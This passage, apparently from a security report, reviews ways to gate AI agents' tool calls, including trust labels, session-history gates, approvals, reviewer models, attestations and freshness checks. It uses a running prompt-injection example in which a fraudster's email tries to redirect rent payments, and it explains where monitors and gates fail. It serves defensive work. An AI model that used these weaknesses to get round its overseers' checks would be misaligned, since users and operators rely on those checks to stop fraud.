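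One untrusted input therefore makes the result untrusted. Any text a model writes after reading an email gets the label *U*, even if the email had no effect on the text.

Before each tool call, the harness compares the labels with a policy. It permits the call only if

*ℓ ⊑ π_f* and *ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ* for every argument *i*

Here *ℓ* is the label of the text the model had read when it chose the call, and *ℓᵢ* is the label of argument *i*. The *π* terms are the least trusted labels the policy accepts, and *⊑* means "at least as trusted as".

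Other labels protect secrets by listing who may read each item. Data made from two items is readable only by people on both lists. If the tenant and landlord may read the lease but only the tenant may read her bank statements, only she may read a summary of both. The harness can then block an injected instruction to send that summary to the landlord.

In a simple agent, reading one email makes the whole context untrusted, and the harness then refuses every payment. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this with two models. A planning model chooses the tool calls without seeing untrusted content, and a quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. Suppose the tenant says, "Pay the $500 rent to the account in my landlord's latest email", and the latest email is the fraudster's:

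1. The planning model reads the request, which is trusted, and calls the mailbox search.
2. The harness stores the email in a variable, `email_1`, with the label *U*. The planning model sees only the variable's name.
3. The quarantined model extracts the account number. The harness stores it in `account_1`, which inherits the label *U*.
4. The planning model writes `send_payment(account=account_1, amount=500)`. The decision to pay and the amount are both trusted, because they come from the tenant's request.
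5. The policy requires a trusted account number, so the harness refuses the transfer or asks the tenant.

The harness would refuse an account number even from the landlord's real email, so no step in this sequence depends on recognising a suspicious one. The tenant therefore has to confirm the number or choose a saved payee.

The check in step 5 is essential because if the policy covered only the decision to pay, the money would go to the fraudster even though the planning model had never read his email. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), who built FIDES at Microsoft, found in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that every planner they tested allowed practical attacks when they turned the policy checks off.

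In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what the tools return, which rules out requests such as "do the tasks on my to-do list". FIDES lets the planner read a variable's contents, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted and later payments need approval. The FIDES planner can also query the quarantined model for an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for an injected instruction.

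*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses two screeners to estimate which earlier text a tool call depends on. One asks a language model, and the other uses the agent's attention, a measure of how strongly it draws on each piece of text. This avoids treating everything after an email as untrusted, but the trust labels depend partly on a model's behaviour, which the email may be able to influence.

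### What the labels cost

FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had appropriate policies. RTBAS stopped every targeted attack and lost 2% of task performance under attack. AgentDojo's fixed attacks are a weaker test of RTBAS than of FIDES, because an attacker might learn to fool the screeners in RTBAS, while rewording an email doesn't change the label FIDES gives it.

Estimates of how defences of this kind affect task completion use different baselines. Kolluri and colleagues report that a protected agent completes up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than an unprotected one. Costa and colleagues compare two agents under the same policy, and report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

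Kolluri and colleagues consider the second comparison unfair, because a real unprotected agent would ask a person to approve its consequential actions. They therefore count approvals as well as completed tasks. On AgentDojo, basic labels reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Their planner, Prudentia, has access to the labels and rules and can plan around them. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when no approvals were allowed, and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

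Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document, which changes its label from *U* to *T*. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But if a fraudster has hidden an eleventh task in the email, the endorsement covers that too. The approval counts come from runs without attacks and assume that the user always agrees, so they don't show whether people would notice the extra task.

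### Judging an action by the session so far

A gate can also use the history of the session. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, proposes a specification for this. After action *n*, the record is

*Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∪ {aₙ, oₙ, δₙ}*

where *aₙ* is the action, *oₙ* is its output and *δₙ* contains derived facts, such as the sensitivity of the data the agent has read. Data that no rule can classify gets the highest sensitivity level. The gate then makes one of five decisions:

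| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Allow | The rent goes to the saved landlord on the usual date |
| Deny | The assistant tries to email bank statements to a stranger |
| Modify | The gate removes an optional express fee and sends the payment |
| Step up | The payee is new, so the payment waits for a person's approval |
| Defer | The list of saved payees is unavailable, so the payment waits until the gate can check it |

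The gate must defer an action if a rule depends on a missing fact, or if two rules of equal priority conflict. If nothing resolves the problem in time, the gate denies the action by default. Any action that needs the deferred action's result must wait too. A limit on the number of waiting actions prevents a backlog.

AARM also lets context turn a refusal into permission. For example, an agent that normally can't delete records may be allowed to when the user has asked it to clean up her test data. This is safe only if the evidence comes from the user. In one version of AARM, the gate can also use the agent's reasoning to judge whether an action is legitimate. That fails the test above, because the agent writes its own reasoning and a hostile email can influence what it writes.

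Another optional signal measures how far an action has drifted from the request. Software turns the request *r₀* and the action *aₙ* into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculates

*d = 1 − cosine(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))*

This could catch an assistant that starts by checking the rent and ends up reading medical records. It would probably miss a changed account number, because paying the landlord and paying a fraudster look almost identical. It is reasonable to stop an action because of a high score, but a low score shouldn't be grounds for permitting one. Errico reports no tests, so it isn't known how often these rules would block legitimate work.

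### Permissions that only shrink

Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, proposes a simpler use of history. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes a "Trust Ratchet" that removes some of an agent's permissions after a risky event, such as reading confidential data. The agent can't regain them during the same task, even if a person approves.

In his example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers. The agent starts with permission to contact the processor's support desk. When the report arrives, the harness withholds it from the model until every enforcement point has confirmed that this permission is gone. A note planted in one of the ledgers later instructs the agent to attach the full account history to a support case, but the harness does not allow it. If the agent tries to connect to the support desk directly, a separate network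 control blocks it.

The restriction has to take effect before the agent sees the data, because otherwise the agent could send the data out first. The agent can still post its result to the finance team, but only as a status and totals in a fixed format. Data could still leak if an attacker controlled an approved destination, and coarse rules will block some harmless work. Silverlock gives no test results.

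Silverlock also leaves open the problem of shared assistants, which might use the tenant's bank statements to answer her flatmate's question. Labels on the data could help, but he knows of no widely deployed system that carries them from retrieval to the final answer.

### Small payments and a total limit

A limit on each payment can fail to prevent harm that builds up over several payments (see the section on gates). Surapani and colleagues count limits on such combinations of actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

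Suppose the tenant lets her assistant pay bills from new companies, up to $200 each and $600 a month in total. A fraudster sends four invoices for $180:

| Invoice | Within $200? | Total if paid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | $180 | Allow |
| 2 | Yes | $360 | Allow |
| 3 | Yes | $540 | Allow |
| 4 | Yes | $720 | Refuse |

The monthly limit only reduces the tenant's loss from $720 to $540. It would also make the gate block a genuine $90 repair bill, because that bill would bring the total to $630.

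Even this simple limit is easy to get wrong. If invoices 3 and 4 arrive together, two copies of the gate may both read a total of $360 and both approve. The gate therefore has to reserve the money before it sends a payment, and check that

*paid + reserved + new amount ≤ limit*

If the bank's confirmation gets lost, the money should stay reserved until the gate confirms whether the payment went through. The total must also be kept in the tenant's account. AARM's history covers one session and Cloudflare's restrictions cover one task, so a total kept in either would reset to zero with each new session or task. If the assistant can also pay by credit card, both payment methods need to count toward the same total.

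Running totals can't catch harmful combinations of messages. Suppose the assistant emails a courier that nobody will be home on Friday, then sends him the door code in another email. Each message may be reasonable, but together they let him into an empty flat. A rule could forbid that pair, but only if somebody anticipated it. Errico also lists tracking data through a model's summaries and paraphrases as an open problem. Labels handle this cautiously by marking everything the model writes after reading a secret, but they wouldn't stop these emails if the courier was allowed to read both facts.

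### Conditions that can't offset one another

With this many facts available, a designer may be tempted to combine them into one score. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, argues against this for conditions that an action must meet. His "Right-to-Act" rule, like EBL-Core's, allows an action only if every required condition holds. A scoring system instead allows the action if

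*w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ ≥ θ*

where each *x* is a signal between 0 and 1, each *w* is its weight and *θ* is the threshold. Suppose the signals for a rent payment are a valid login, the usual amount, the usual date and a known payee. Each has a weight of 0.25, and the threshold is 0.7. A payment to the fraudster on the usual date gets 0.75, so it goes through. The three favourable signals have made up for the unknown payee.

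Lavi's proof generalises this example. It assumes that the other signals can reach the threshold without the failed one, which depends on the weights. A threshold of 0.8 would block the payment above. In general, a failed condition *k* always blocks the action if the other weights add up to less than *θ*. *k* is then a strict requirement, as Lavi acknowledges in a corollary.

Keeping requirements separate is still useful in practice, because adding a condition to Lavi's rule can't weaken the existing ones. Adding a signal to a weighted score can. If somebody later adds a fifth signal with a weight of 0.25 and leaves the threshold at 0.8, the four signals other than the known payee can add up to 1.0, so a known payee is no longer required.

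A failed condition can lead to further review rather than a final refusal. In Lavi's example, a platform's software classifies an account as abusive with high confidence but hasn't checked whether someone else has taken over the user's device. The rule sends the case to a person or asks for more information instead of suspending the account. Lavi doesn't explain how to choose the conditions, and a condition such as "sufficient evidence" may itself need a score and a threshold.

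### Current evidence about the agent

Permission can also depend on evidence that the agent is fit for the task. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates two questions about a piece of evidence *e*. It counts at time *t* only if

*Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)*

where *Xₜ* is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Suppose the company behind the rent assistant tested it thoroughly and then replaced the model. The test report is still genuine, but it describes a different system. The company could require approval for every payment until it had tested the new model.

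An agent's authority can also change while the agent stays the same. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent tested in calm markets. After a severe disruption, the tests no longer apply, and the agent may have to trade smaller amounts, ask for approval or only make recommendations. Each change in authority gets a new number, called an epoch. The system refuses an order approved under epoch 41 if epoch 42 has begun by the time the order reaches the market. A later section examines this kind of check.

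Shajari and Silverlock disagree about whether lost authority may return. Shajari lets it recover when new evidence supports it, up to a ceiling set by the person or organisation that authorised the agent. This suits a long-running trading agent, which would otherwise lose more of its authority with every disruption. But an attacker who can forge or influence the evidence could restore permissions that the agent should have lost. Silverlock's rule removes that risk within a task, but requires a new task when the work needs a lost permission.

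An agent's own report that it is working properly fails the criterion above, so the evidence should come from independent tests and monitoring. Shajari tested the design only on trading, with a simulated broker. The software followed its rules in those tests, but they don't show that the rules would prevent harm in a real market.

### Context lost between components

Even accurate context is useless if it doesn't reach the component that needs it. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives an example that applies to the rent payment. A gate approves a payment to "landlord", a name that refers to a saved account. Another program, called an adapter, then looks up the account number and prepares the request for the bank. An attacker who controls the adapter can insert their own account number and sign the request.

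The signature is valid because the adapter produced the request, but it doesn't show that "landlord" refers to that account. A fingerprint of the action doesn't help if the system computes it after the adapter has run, because the fingerprint will match the attacker's payment. The bank needs evidence that the payment it received is the one the gate approved.

Continuity, Zheng and Yang's system, requires a separately signed record from a trusted directory that links "landlord" to the account ending 2093. More generally, each component has a contract specifying what it needs from earlier components, what it guarantees to later ones, which fields it must leave alone and which changes it may make. A verifier checks every step back to the original grant of authority. Each signing key works for only one role, so an adapter can't issue its own grant or directory record.

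Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, tested 32 kinds of fault in four settings, with 20 variations of each. That made 2,560 simulated attacks:

| Design | Attacks that caused harm |
|---|---|
| Checks only that the tool is on an approved list | 100% |
| Ties the permit to the exact final action | 81.3% |
| Checks policy at the gate and ties the permit to the final action | 65.6% |
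| Continuity | 0% |

The third design, which checks both ends of the process but not what happens between them, shows the problem most clearly. Continuity also completed all 700 legitimate tasks and asked for further approval in all 200 cases where permission was unclear. Checking a chain took a median of 4.21 milliseconds.

These results show that Continuity enforces its own rules. Zheng and Yang chose the faults, and the weaker designs were simplified versions built for comparison, not existing products. Zheng and Yang assumed that an attacker already controlled the language model, so they didn't use one in the tests.

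The system also relies on the harness to record everything the model reads. The verifier can confirm that nobody has altered that record, but it can't detect whether the harness left out an email the model read.

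## Permission from supervisors

Facts about the session may not be enough to decide whether to allow a payment. AARM, for example, holds a payment to a new payee until a person approves it. That person acts as a supervisor, a party outside the agent that reviews a proposed action and can permit or refuse it. A supervisor can also be another language model, or an institution whose separate services each confirm one fact. Supervisors can catch mistakes that no rule covers, but only if the gate can verify who gave an answer and which action it covers.

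*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out ten principles for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, keep its access minimal, temporary and revocable, and involve people as the stakes rise. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and call for a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST doesn't expect any single measure to stop a confused deputy, and accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle.

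### What a person approves

Suppose the assistant asks the tenant to "approve agent action", and she taps yes, intending to pay her landlord. The assistant then reads the fraudster's email and changes the account number. Her approval covers the new payment too, because the prompt didn't specify a payment. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky criticises similar wording, "Continue with agent action". He recommends that the screen show the recipient, the exact change, the money or data at stake and the consequences, with a visible way to refuse or ask a question.

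A record of the tenant's approval might contain:

```
action_hash:  7be1...40c2
approver:     tenant, using the passkey on her phone
displayed:    "Pay $500.00 to landlord, account ending 2093,
              October rent, no fee"
decision:     approve
nonce:        a random value, used once
issued:       1 October 2026, 14:01:50 UTC
expires:      1 October 2026, 14:07:00 UTC
signature:    computed by the phone over every field above
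```

| Field | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Action hash | The assistant changes the payee after the tenant approves |
| Approver | The flatmate approves a payment from her account |
| Displayed text | Nobody can tell later whether the screen misled her |
| Nonce | Someone uses a copy of the approval to get a second payment |
| Issue and expiry times | An approval from last month releases a payment today |

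The hash, or digest, covers every field of the canonical action, so changing the payee voids the approval. The tenant can still pay the new account, but she has to approve the payment again after seeing the new account number. A person can't read a hash, so the record also needs the text she was shown, which trusted software should generate from the same canonical action.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approval process for company payments. Its writers are executives at ChainIT, which sells identity and payment software. In their design, the approver must have her own authority over the payment, because a correct signature from someone without it is worthless. Approval of a batch counts only if it covers each payment individually. An approval leaves the agent's standing permissions unchanged, so if the tenant approves one payment to a new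 plumber, the assistant must ask again before the next one.

### Proof that the agent cannot supply

An approval doesn't show that a supervisor gave permission if the agent can click the approve button itself. In Biometric Update, Vuppala accepts a logged-in session for routine requests but recommends that riskier ones require something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check that a live person is present. According to Tsipursky, Oracle announced plans in October 2026 to let businesses require an authorised employee to pass a biometric check before an agent carries out a sensitive operation.

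A passkey is a private key held by a phone, computer or password manager. A service sends a challenge, the user unlocks the key with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the challenge. If the gate builds the challenge from the approval record, the signature applies only to that payment. The agent can request a signature, but it can't provide a fingerprint to unlock the key.

One-time codes are weaker than passkeys because the user has to type them and can therefore pass them on. In NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, Fisher and Galluzzo warn that somebody could misuse elicitation to request passwords or other secrets. Elicitation is a Model Context Protocol feature for asking the user for more information during a task. If the tenant types her bank's code into the chat, the assistant could use it to confirm a different payment.

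Approval should happen on a device the assistant can't control. If a tenant approves a payment on a laptop where the assistant operates the browser, the assistant might alter the page around the passkey prompt. The prompt usually identifies the website but not the payment, so she relies on that page to know what she is signing. Her phone is safer if the bank's own app displays the payment details. But the phone adds little protection if the assistant can also open the password manager that holds her passkey.

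The transaction shown on a screen can differ from the one that is signed, which security engineers call the "what you see is what you sign" problem. Blackburn and colleagues point out that European payment rules already require the authentication code to be linked to the specific amount and payee.

Even an accurate display can't protect someone who believes a false story. If the tenant has read the email about the landlord's new bank details, she may see the fraudster's account number on her phone and approve it because she expected a new number. The record would be complete and the signature valid. Blackburn and colleagues say their design leaves this risk open. The harness has the information to warn her that the number came from that morning's email and that she has never paid the account before. This warning might help, but only if she takes it seriously.

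### Approving by habit

People also approve requests without reading them. NIST compares this with an attack on login systems in which someone who has stolen a password keeps sending prompts to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one. An agent's repeated prompts can get its user into the same habit without any attacker, because each prompt interrupts the user's work and clicking "allow" dismisses it. NIST gives no figures for how often this happens.

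A high approval rate doesn't prove that a user is approving requests without reading them, since most of what an agent proposes may be fine. Suppose an assistant asks a user to approve 1,000 payments, 10 of them fraudulent. A user who catches nine of the fraudulent payments approves 99.1% of the requests, while one who never reads them approves 100% and lets through ten times as many fraudulent payments.

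The useful measurement is how many bad requests people catch. Tsipursky suggests a test in which an agent proposes a convincing purchase, then quietly changes one of its terms. The company measures whether employees notice, whether the system cancels the original approval, and whether the executed purchase matches the approved one. The last two measurements matter even when employees are attentive, because someone who has already approved a purchase may never see the change.

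In the Progent tests described earlier, a careful approver did only slightly better than software imitating a careless one, because the initial rules had already stopped most attacks. The approver's care matters much more in a system with no other protection.

Asking supervisors for permission less often also helps. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports guidance from security specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a training organisation. They recommend sending every high-impact action to a person, however confident the software is, and letting low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. If the operator classifies actions well, this limits requests to those where a mistake could do serious harm or the software is less confident.

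NIST also mentions approved "flight plans", in which the user agrees to a series of actions in advance. The tenant could approve twelve monthly payments of $500 to the account ending 2093 and see no more prompts unless something changed. The tenant would make one careful decision instead of twelve routine ones, but a mistake in the plan would repeat every month, so the plan should list the payments and accounts exactly.

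### A second model as reviewer

A language model can review far more proposals than a person can without getting bored. OpenAI already uses one to review Codex's actions, and DRIFT uses one to judge unplanned calls.

The damage a fooled reviewer can do depends on its powers. If it can only block actions, it can't add a permission. DRIFT's reviewer can add calls to the plan, and this flexibility recovered much of the lost work but also let more attacks succeed.

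The case for a second model rests on independence. Suppose a hostile email misleads the agent with probability *a*, and the reviewer then passes the resulting payment with probability *m*. The fraudster succeeds with probability

*a × m*

If a malicious email fools the agent 10% of the time and the reviewer's miss rate, *m*, is also 10%, then 1% of these attacks succeed. This miss rate must be measured on cases where the email has already fooled the agent. A reviewer that catches 90% of ordinary bad proposals may do much worse on these, especially if it is the same model reading the same email. If the reviewer always repeats the agent's mistake, *m* is 1 and the review doesn't reduce the risk.

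In OpenAI's tests with human attackers, the second model cut the attackers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%, which makes *m* about 0.6. That benefit is much smaller than it would be if the two models failed independently. The estimate is rough because the attackers could adapt to whichever defence they faced, but it suggests that a reviewer prevents a substantial minority of failures.

Using a reviewer model from another company may not make its errors independent of the agent's, because all four models that Ye and colleagues probed shared the same confusion about who had written a text. An email that exploits this weakness in the agent may exploit it in the reviewer too.

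Changing what the reviewer reads is probably more useful. The harness could give it the tenant's own messages, the canonical payment and a label showing that the account number came from an email, but withhold the email itself. The fraudster would then have no direct way to address the reviewer. Some of the email's text could still reach the reviewer, for instance in the payment's purpose field, which the agent may have copied from the email. The reviewer would also lose context that might have pointed to fraud, such as an odd tone or a sudden demand for same-day payment.

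Even reading the email wouldn't solve the hardest cases, because a second text-only model has the same limit as the first. The system from He and Yu reduces its dependence on one kind of judgement by requiring at least two types of evaluator. Several copies of one model count as a single type.

### Institutions that vouch for facts

A pharmacist dispensing a controlled drug needs to know that the doctor has a valid licence, but doesn't assess the doctor's reasoning. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, June 2026) applies this kind of institutional check to agents. In its "courier pattern", the agent plans freely but has no authority to execute high-risk actions. It collects evidence from independent services and carries it to a hub, which decides whether the action can go ahead.

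His main example is an agent that wants to release new software to customers:

1. The agent declares the action. The hub issues a random intent identifier, such as `int-7f3a`, and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent contacts the services responsible for each fact. Each service checks its fact and returns an attestation, a signed statement that includes the intent identifier and an expiry time.
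3. The agent submits the attestations. The hub checks each signature, confirms that every attestation has the right identifier and hasn't expired, and makes sure that none is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed policy to the facts. If the policy permits the release, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow token for it. It then records the decision in a log that reveals later changes.

| Service | Facts it attests | What the policy requires |
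|---|---|---|
| Automated testing | Test results and the share of code they cover | All tests pass, with at least 80% coverage |
| Code review | Approvals and open comments | At least two approvals and no open comments |
| Security scan | Serious vulnerabilities | None rated critical or high |

The agent can't forge a test result because it doesn't have the testing service's key, and it can't reuse a result from an earlier release because the identifier would be wrong. An ordinary gate at the tool call might confirm that the tool is permitted and its arguments are plausible without being able to check whether the tests had passed.

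The hub can also require evidence of an earlier action. In Salfeld-Nebgen's medical example, an agent tries to prescribe a controlled drug to a transferred patient. The policy requires attestations about the patient, drug interactions and the prescriber's licence, as well as a signed receipt showing that the patient's medical records were released under the same system.

In the example attestations, the testing service signs the result and the intent identifier, but the signed fields don't identify the version of the software it tested. Unless something else ties the intent to one version, an agent that can choose what to send for testing might collect a pass for a safe version and release another. The hub also receives only the attestations that the agent submits, so an agent could rerun an unreliable test until it passed, and the hub's checks wouldn't reveal the earlier failures. Including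 a hash of the software in every attestation would close the first gap, and having the testing service report failures directly to the hub would address the second.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges other limits. A signature shows that a service made a statement, but the statement may be false if someone has compromised the service or stolen its key. The hub also can't check whether the declared action matches what the user wanted, and an agent could split a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the policy. Collecting several attestations takes time, so he recommends the method for high-stakes actions and ordinary controls for the rest. His working code has been public since May 2026. The paper illustrates the design with the two examples but reports no attack tests or speed measurements, so it gives little evidence of how well the design resists an attacker.

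### Who in an organisation may approve

A company's hub must also be able to check whose approval counts. *Provable Authority* provides a versioned record of who may act, in what role, for what purpose, within what limits and for how long. The record also specifies when a payment needs more than one approver. Each change creates a new version, so an auditor can see who had authority on a given day.

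Blackburn and colleagues illustrate it with an invented company, Acme. Its record gives these permissions to Jane, the finance director, and to a purchasing agent:

| Who | May do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Jane | Approve payments to suppliers | Up to $100,000 each, with a second approver above $25,000 |
| Purchasing agent | Pay approved cloud suppliers | Up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a month, with no right to delegate |
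| Purchasing agent | Prepare larger payments or payments to new suppliers | Needs the required human approvers before any money moves |

The agent can pay a routine $3,800 invoice by itself. If it proposes paying $50,000 to a new supplier, Jane and a second authorised person must both approve the same hash. The system then checks the policy and everyone's status again before it issues a single-use credential for that payment. If somebody changes the bank account after Jane approves, her approval no longer applies, and both people have to start again. The same rules cover a payment Jane initiates without an agent.

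Requiring two people to approve a payment makes it harder for one dishonest or careless employee to release it. But if both check the payment against the same forged invoice, they may make the same mistake, just as two models can when they read the same email. The second approver is more useful if she confirms the bank details by calling a number already on file.

The record is only as trustworthy as the people who can change it, since an administrator who can add himself as an approver can also authorise payments. Blackburn and colleagues describe an architecture and an illustrative scenario but report no tests, so there is no evidence yet of how the system performs in a real company. Their claims are fairly restrained for a company paper. They say the design isn't fraud-proof and doesn't protect against collusion or an attacker who compromises ChainIT itself.

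### When the supervisor is absent

An agent will eventually need approval from someone who is unavailable. Vuppala's article in Biometric Update describes a hypothetical employee, Emily, who needs access to a dashboard before a meeting the next day. The dashboard's owner is away, so she asks an AI assistant to grant her access. The application refuses because the assistant is only allowed to file requests. Her request stays pending, and the assistant offers to send it to a backup approver if the company's policy names one.

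The facts behind a stored request may change while it waits for approval. When somebody approves Emily's request, a separate service reads the details from the stored request and ignores any the agent supplies. It checks that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. If Emily has moved to another team, the request goes back for review.

| Response | Benefit | Cost in the rent example |
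|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No money moves without approval | The tenant has to start again, and may pay a late fee |
| Wait | The request is ready when she returns | The rent may still be late, and the details need checking again |
| Ask a backup approver | The payment can go ahead on time | A second person has power over her account and may know less about the payment |
| Use an emergency route | The payment goes ahead without the usual approval | Anyone who can fake an emergency can use it |

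An emergency route that skips approval can save money when delay is expensive, but fraudsters have a reason to claim urgency. Suppose late rent costs the tenant $50 and a payment to a fraudster costs $500. Paying without approval would be worthwhile if fewer than about one in ten such payments were fraudulent, and the share among all rent payments is probably far lower. But it can be higher among payments marked urgent. Imagine 10,000 rent payments, of which 10 are fraudulent and all 10 are marked urgent. If only 50 of the genuine payments are urgent, one in six payments on the emergency route is fraudulent. Letting all 60 through would lose $5,000 to fraud, while refusing them would cost $2,500 in late fees.

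The tenant can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what an emergency permits. She might let the assistant pay up to $500 to her landlord's saved account if she doesn't answer within a day, and have the bank notify her immediately when it does. The assistant still couldn't pay the fraudster's account, however urgent his email sounded. The harness would have to measure the delay itself, because an assistant that could declare her absent could give itself permission to pay.

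Emergency powers to stop an action can be broader. If the assistant or a relative can freeze outgoing payments while the tenant is away, a false alarm may make the rent late, but it can't send her money to a stranger. Stopping some agents is also dangerous, such as one that adjusts the cooling in a hospital's medicine store. The operator then needs a backup approver who is on duty, or a safe default that keeps the equipment running until somebody answers.

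## Checking that a permission is still valid

A permission that was correct when the tenant gave it can be wrong by the time the money moves. Suppose she approves the $500 rent at noon. Two minutes later her landlord phones to say he is closing his account, so she withdraws the approval. The signature on the approval is still valid and it has not expired, so the gate also has to check whether she has withdrawn it.

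| Question | Evidence | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the approval genuine? | A signature | A fraudster writes his own approval |
| Is it recent? | A timestamp or a nonce | Someone resends September's approval in October |
| Are the facts behind it still true? | The current status of the approval, the payee and the rules | The bank pays after the tenant has changed her mind |

### A genuine message can be old

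In 1990, Burrows, Abadi and Needham, in *A Logic of Authentication*, set out formal rules for what a computer may conclude from a message. Suppose the bank shares a secret key with the tenant and receives a message *X* encrypted with that key. The bank may conclude only that she *once said* X. Two further rules take it from there:

*once said X* and *X is fresh* ⟹ *she believes X now*

*she believes X now* and *she has authority over X* ⟹ *the bank may believe X*

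"Fresh" means that nobody sent *X* before the current exchange began. The rules also assume that whatever a party believes during an exchange stays true until the exchange ends. This is reasonable for a one-second login, but an agent's task may last an hour, and the tenant can change her mind in that time.

A well-known mistake shows why a message's age needs a check of its own. In 1978, Needham and Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers on a network agree on a secret key with help from a trusted server. With the assistant's harness and the bank as the two computers, it works like this:

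1. The harness asks the server for a key to use with the bank.
2. The server sends the harness a new key, *K*, and a ticket. The ticket contains *K* and the harness's name, encrypted so that only the bank can read it.
3. The harness forwards the ticket to the bank.
4. The bank encrypts a random number with *K* and sends it to the harness, which subtracts one and sends back the result, also encrypted with *K*.

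Suppose a thief recorded the ticket in March and finds the old key *K* in a discarded log in October. He sends the ticket to the bank again. The bank opens it, finds *K*, and sends a random number encrypted with *K*, which the thief can answer. The server issued that ticket, so the bank has no reason to reject it. The thief's correct answer proves only that he has *K* now, so the bank can't tell that *K* is months old.

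Denning and Sacco described this weakness in *Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols* (1981). In *Authentication Revisited*, Schroeder, Gifford and Needham summarise the criticism as saying that an enemy could keep up the pretence "indefinitely". Denning and Sacco proposed that the server put the time in the ticket, so the bank can refuse an old one. This also makes the exchange in step 4 unnecessary. Kerberos, a login system developed at MIT, builds on the same protocol and gives each ticket a timestamp and a lifetime.

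### Five ways to limit a permission's age

| Method | Use in the rent example | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The bank refuses an approval issued more than five minutes ago | The two clocks are secure and roughly agree | A clock is wrong, or someone resends the approval within five minutes |
| Nonce | The bank sends a random number and accepts only an approval that includes it | The tenant's device is online to answer | The facts change after she answers |
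| Counter | Each approval has a higher number than the one before | The bank remembers the last number | The bank restores an old backup, or approvals arrive out of order |
| Version number, or epoch | The approval names version 7 of the landlord's details, and the bank refuses it once they reach version 8 | Every relevant change raises the number, and the bank knows the current one | A change gets no number, or the bank reads an old copy |
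| Lease | The approval lapses after five minutes unless the issuer renews it | Both sides measure time accurately | The tenant withdraws it before it lapses |

Bruce Schneier cautions in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* that a secure and accurate clock is "not a trivial problem in itself". If the bank's clock runs ten minutes slow, the bank will accept approvals for ten minutes after they expire. Even with perfect clocks, a copy of an approval sent within the permitted period looks as recent as the original. A protocol library kept by LSV, a French computer science laboratory, records such an attack on Denning and Sacco's own design. For this reason, aiAuthZ combines its 300-second window with a nonce.

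Timestamps remain popular because they require fewer messages than nonces, which need a question and an answer for every approval. *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces* (Neuman and Stubblebine, 1993) reports that most login systems in production used timestamps by then, and that they are necessary if a user is to log in several times without making a new request each time. The textbook chapter *Authentication Protocols* describes how a timestamp can work as a nonce when the clocks disagree. The bank sends its own time to the tenant's phone, the phone signs it and returns it, and the bank compares it with its own clock.

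The word "epoch" has two meanings here. In Shajari's trading system, a new epoch begins when the agent's authority changes. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a standard for checking the condition of a remote device, treats epochs as a way of keeping time, alongside clocks and nonces. *Epoch Markers*, a draft standard by Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2025), describes a central system, the Epoch Bell, that sends every computer a marker. Each new marker begins a new epoch for the computers that receive it. They don't need clocks, but a computer that misses a marker may keep accepting messages from the previous epoch.

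Software can undo any of these methods by reusing an old result. In an agent toolkit from Microsoft, two agents can verify each other once and reuse the stored result. Microsoft's *RFC 9334 RATS architecture alignment* describes an option that adds a second nonce and ignores the stored result, so every call triggers a new verification.

### Sixty-two seconds after the withdrawal

Stored results also delay the effect of withdrawing an approval. Suppose the gate checks with an approval service that the tenant's approval is still active and stores each result for 60 seconds to save time. Suppose also that a payment takes two seconds to reach the bank.

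| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The tenant approves the payment, and the approval is due to expire at 12:05 |
| Just before 12:02:00 | The gate asks for the status, and the service answers "active" |
| 12:02:00 | The tenant withdraws her approval |
| Just before 12:03:00 | The gate relies on the stored answer and sends the payment |
| Just before 12:03:02 | The bank moves the money |

The longest possible delay is the sum of the two intervals:

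*60 seconds stored + 2 seconds in transit = 62 seconds*

The expiry time doesn't help the tenant here, because it would have allowed the payment for another two minutes. If she withdrew her permission at 12:04:30 and the bank checked the expiry time when the payment arrived, it would help, because the payment could go through for only another 30 seconds. If the gate stopped storing answers, there would still be a two-second gap while the payment was in transit.

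Security engineers call the interval between checking a fact and relying on it a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In ordinary programs the gap is often a few milliseconds, but an agent may spend minutes reading documents and generating text between the check and the action. If the gate checks the approval before a three-minute planning job and doesn't check again, the delay in this example could reach 242 seconds, and only the 12:05 expiry would limit it.

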